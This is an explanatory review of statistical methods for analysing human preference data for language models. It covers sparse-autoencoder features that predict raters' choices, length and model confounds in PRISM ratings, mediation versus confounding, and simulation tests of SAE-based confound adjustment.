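Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used SAEs to find out which properties of an answer predict people's choices. Movva and colleagues released a first version in October 2025. The method builds on *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), in which some of the same researchers used SAE features to generate scientific hypotheses from text data. It has four steps:

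1. Convert answers A and B into text embeddings (one vector for each whole text) and subtract B's vector from A's.
2. Train an SAE on these differences, with only 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair. A feature is positive if A has more of some property and negative if B does.
3. Have a language model describe each feature from five pairs. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if its judgments don't correlate significantly with the feature's strength.
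4. For each remaining feature, fit a logistic regression that controls for length:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ)

Here *z* is the feature's strength, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number into a probability. The researchers report how much the win rate changes between pairs where A has the feature and pairs where B has it, with the difference in length held constant.

The embeddings come from a separate model, so the features describe the texts and not the networks that wrote them. In five of the study's seven datasets, the features predicted the choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model trained for that task.

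Many features kept a large association after the length control, for example:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 |
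| Reddit | Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| Reddit | Detailed answer of several sentences with explanations | −10 |
| Tulu | Short, minimal answer | −34 |

Several of these features describe length itself, possibly because the regression uses the plain difference in word count. A gap of 50 words therefore counts the same between answers of 5 and 55 words as between answers of 500 and 550. If people notice the first gap more than the second, part of the effect of length remains, and a feature for very short answers can capture it. Movva and colleagues mention that features resembling length emerge without the control, but they don't publish the coefficients with and without it side by side, so it is unclear how much the control changed them.

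Length is also the only control in the regression. There is no term for the model that wrote the answer, so if better models use more headings and lists, formatting will predict wins even among raters who don't care about it. The regression also omits the prompt, and that omission probably explains the result for sustainability. About 75% of the people who rated the Community Alignment answers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental concerns is probably not the reason. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping.

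The researchers say they cannot be sure that the features cause people's preferences, but that a model trained on the choices can learn a feature whether or not it causes them. They tested this on LMArena, a website where users compare models. The users often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model, which learns to score answers as people would. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The original choices therefore affected what the reward model learned, whatever the users' reasons for them. A coefficient estimated with length held constant may be the wrong quantity for predicting what a model will learn, because the model can also learn to score longer answers higher.

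### Length in 29,347 ratings

A study from October 2026 controls for both the prompt and the producing model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same opening prompt. The regression was

rating = conversation effect + Σ (weight × property) + model effect + position effect + error

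The conversation effect is a separate constant for each conversation, so the weights come only from comparisons between answers that one person received to one prompt. The model effect adjusts for how well people rate each model in general, and the position effect for where the answer appeared on the screen. The researchers measured twelve properties directly from the text, without an SAE. These are six of the weights:

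| Property | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length (logarithm of the word count) | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Refusals and statements such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 |

Of all twelve, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Lists were still associated with the ratings when length and the model that wrote the answer were held constant, which makes it less likely that formatting predicts wins only because better models use it.

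Seven of the properties stood in for qualities that a survey had asked the participants about, such as factuality and helpfulness. The other five, including length, were not in the survey. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variance within conversations. Adding the seven stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. The seven uniquely explain 2.5% of the variance in the two-set partition, the other five uniquely explain 3.0%, and the two sets share only 0.6%.

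The stand-ins measure content poorly, so the small overlap may not mean that people reward length regardless of what an answer contains. For factuality, Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. At the same density, an answer twice as long contains twice as many of these items. The coefficient for length therefore still includes any effect of the amount of information, even when density is held constant.

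Other results from the study fit either explanation. People perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Longer answers may have had these qualities, or their length may have given that impression. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, where a good answer may need to be longer.

People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight. This may not show that they care about length itself, because the rules for sorting their comments counted "too vague" as a request for a longer answer, so the measure mixes length with detail.

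The coefficient on length fell from 5.56 to 1.84 points in later turns, when participants chose between two answers from the same model. Some of the 5.56 points may therefore reflect differences between models that a constant for each model does not capture, such as a model that does well only on certain topics. Answers in PRISM were short, with a median of 57 words, and came from models of late 2023, so the result may not apply to assistants that already write several paragraphs.

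### One regression, two causal assumptions

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a feature raises the ratings and has these four answers, with made-up numbers:

| Answer has the feature | Words | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No | 90 | 49 |
| No | 110 | 51 |
| Yes | 190 | 64 |
| Yes | 210 | 66 |

Answers with the feature score 15 points higher on average. A regression that includes length fits the ratings exactly, with 5 points for the feature and 0.1 points for each word. Answers with the feature are also 100 words longer on average, which accounts for the other 10 points.

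If the feature is a worked example that takes 100 words to write, and raters like length itself, adding an example raises the rating by 15 points, partly through length, which makes length a mediator. The coefficient of 5 is the effect of adding an example while cutting 100 words elsewhere. Reporting it as the full effect would miss two thirds of the 15 points. Statisticians call this mistake over-adjustment.

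If the feature is a list layout, the same numbers can have a different explanation. Verbose models may happen to use lists, although turning a paragraph into a list adds no words. In that case, length is a confound. Reformatting an answer as a list raises its rating by only 5 points, and controlling for length corrects the estimate from 15 points to 5.

The data, coefficients and predictions are identical for the worked example and the list, so no test on these four answers could show which number to report. As MacKinnon and colleagues pointed out about mediation and confounding in general, the distinction has to come from outside the data. Here the missing fact is how many words the feature itself adds:

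total effect = 5 + 0.1 × words added by the feature

A feature that adds 40 words has a total effect of 9 points. A researcher could estimate how many words the feature adds by having writers or a language model produce the same answers with and without it. If that isn't possible, the researcher can report both 5 and 15 points and state the assumption behind each.

The formula also assumes that length itself raises ratings. Suppose raters care only about useful content and give 10 points for every 100 words of it, whether or not it is a worked example. Adding a 100-word example to an answer then raises its rating by 10 points. But an equally long answer without the example has 100 more words of other useful content, so a regression that controls for length gives the example a coefficient of zero. If raters found the other content slightly more useful, the coefficient would be negative. This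 may be why detailed answers of several sentences had an estimated effect of −10 points on Reddit. That estimate compares answers with the same number of words, so it doesn't show that readers there dislike detail.

Which effect matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to tell an assistant to add examples needs the total effect, while one who will keep answers at a fixed length needs the effect at constant length.

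The prompt and the model are chosen before the answer is written, so they cannot be mediators, but the answer's length is determined along with its content. Controlling for conversation and model, as Chen and colleagues do, therefore requires weaker assumptions than controlling for length, as Movva and colleagues do.

The 5.56 also depends on controls taken from the answers. About 13% of the PRISM answers stop mid-sentence because they reached a length limit, and the coherence measure counts this as a defect. Holding coherence constant removes long answers' penalty for being cut off, so 5.56 probably overstates what longer answers gained under that limit.

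An experiment would be more informative than another regression. Chen and colleagues propose varying an answer's quality and its concrete properties separately, on comparable prompts. For example, adding padding to some answers and facts to others would show whether raters reward length itself or the added information.

### Text features as the confounds

SAE features can instead serve as the variables to adjust for. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, September 2026) gives the example of whether reading news on a phone makes people more likely to share it than reading it on a computer. The device is the treatment and sharing is the outcome. An article's topic may affect both, so a simple comparison could confuse the effect of the device with that of the topic. Nobody has labeled the topics, but the articles' SAE features may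 represent them.

The researchers trained a 128-feature SAE on text embeddings, with 32 features active for each text. They either adjusted for all the features or first selected a subset. To select it, they started with the features that best predicted the treatment and added more until the remaining ones no longer significantly improved the prediction on held-out texts. They then compared two ways of adjusting.

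*Coarsened exact matching* divides each feature's values into a few bins. Zhong and colleagues used three: zero, below the median of the positive values, and above it. Texts that share the same bin for every feature form a group. The method discards groups that contain only treated or only untreated texts, compares the outcomes of treated and untreated texts within each remaining group, and averages the differences.

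*Double machine learning* fits two models on the text features. One predicts the chance *e* that a text receives the treatment, and the other predicts the outcome *m* it would have without the treatment. To keep overfitting from biasing the result, the method applies both models to texts that it did not use to fit them. A standard formula for the average effect on the treated texts is

effect = [Σ_treated (*y* − *m*) − Σ_untreated (*y* − *m*) × *e*/(1 − *e*)] / number of treated texts

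The first sum compares actual outcomes with predicted ones. The second corrects for errors in the predictions, giving the most weight to untreated texts that resemble treated ones. A simpler version of double machine learning residualises both the treatment and the outcome on the text, much as in the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem but with more flexible models.

### Simulations with a known effect

To test the methods, Zhong and colleagues used real texts with known topics but simulated the treatment and the outcome. The true treatment effect was always 2. In the simplest simulation, posts about computers had an 88% chance of treatment and other posts had a 50% chance, and being about computers added 0.5 to the outcome.

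These settings bias a simple comparison of treated and untreated posts. Among 1,000 posts, of which 250 are about computers, about 220 computer posts and 375 others would receive the treatment, leaving 30 and 375 untreated. Computer posts would make up 37% of the treated group and 7% of the untreated one. Multiplying this difference of 30 percentage points by 0.5 gives a bias of about 0.15, which raises the estimate from 2 to about 2.15. Comparing treated and untreated posts separately within each topic group would recover the 2.

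The adjustment methods received the texts but not the topics. The table gives results for the computer topic and for a harder simulation, in which five overlapping topics of European Union laws were the confounds. Coverage is the share of 100 simulations in which the confidence interval contained the true effect, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval:

| Adjustment | Computer topic: bias | Coverage | Treated texts kept | Five legal topics: bias | Coverage | Treated texts kept |
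|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0% | – | 0.286 | 0% | – |
| Matching, all SAE features | 0.036 | 91% | 0.29% | 0.034 | 92% | 0.25% |
| Matching, selected SAE features | 0.031 | 65% | 15.25% | 0.031 | 91% | 0.42% |
| Double machine learning, all SAE features | 0.048 | 0% | – | 0.132 | 0% | – |
| Double machine learning, original embeddings | 0.187 | 0% | – | 0.291 | 0% | – |

Matching on SAE features removed most of the bias but kept very few texts. With 128 features and three bins each, two texts rarely fall in the same bin for every feature, so only about 30 of some 11,000 treated posts remained in the simulation. The resulting intervals are wide, which explains part of the high coverage. Losing so many texts did not add bias here because the simulated effect was the same for every text. If real effects differ between texts, an estimate from 0.3% of them may not apply to the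 others.

Selecting features first kept many more computer posts, but coverage fell to 65%. The average bias was slightly smaller, so narrower intervals probably explain much of the drop in coverage.

The intervals from double machine learning never contained the true effect in any simulation. In the computer simulation, the estimates were wrong by almost the same amount each time, with a bias of 0.048 and a standard deviation of about 0.003 or less, so a researcher who saw only the narrow interval would have no sign of a problem. With the original embeddings, adjusting made the bias slightly worse. The researchers used simple linear and logistic models for the predictions and suggest that better-tuned models might help. For the legal texts, they also suspect that some combinations of topics had too few treated or untreated examples.

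Zhong and colleagues conclude that SAE features generally work better than the alternatives in the simpler simulations, but this advantage depends partly on the bins. The main alternative for matching was a topic model, which describes each text by its mix of topics. When they moved the upper boundary from the median to the 80th percentile, the topic model's coverage rose from 0% to 81% for the computer topic and from 28% to 98% in a simulation with three topics, but fell from 59% to 7% for the legal texts. Coverage for matching on all SAE features changed by at most two points in any simulation, so the SAE's clearest advantage may be that it depends less on where the boundary is set.

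Another advantage is that a person can read the descriptions of the selected features and judge whether they are plausible confounds. In the computer simulation, the selection often included features for graphics software and hardware, as expected. But it also included one for baseball in 75 of the 100 runs and one for yeast infections in 79. Both may be valid selections, since a post about baseball, for example, is unlikely to be about computers and so is less likely to be treated. A reader who didn't know how the simulation worked might wrongly reject the result because of them.

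All of this assumes that the text contains every confound and was written before the treatment. If the treatment is a longer answer, the prompt meets the second condition, so a researcher can adjust for its features, which might show that some questions lead to both longer answers and higher ratings. Adjusting for features of the answer would instead compare long and short answers with similar amounts of detail, which would remove any effect of length that comes from the added detail.
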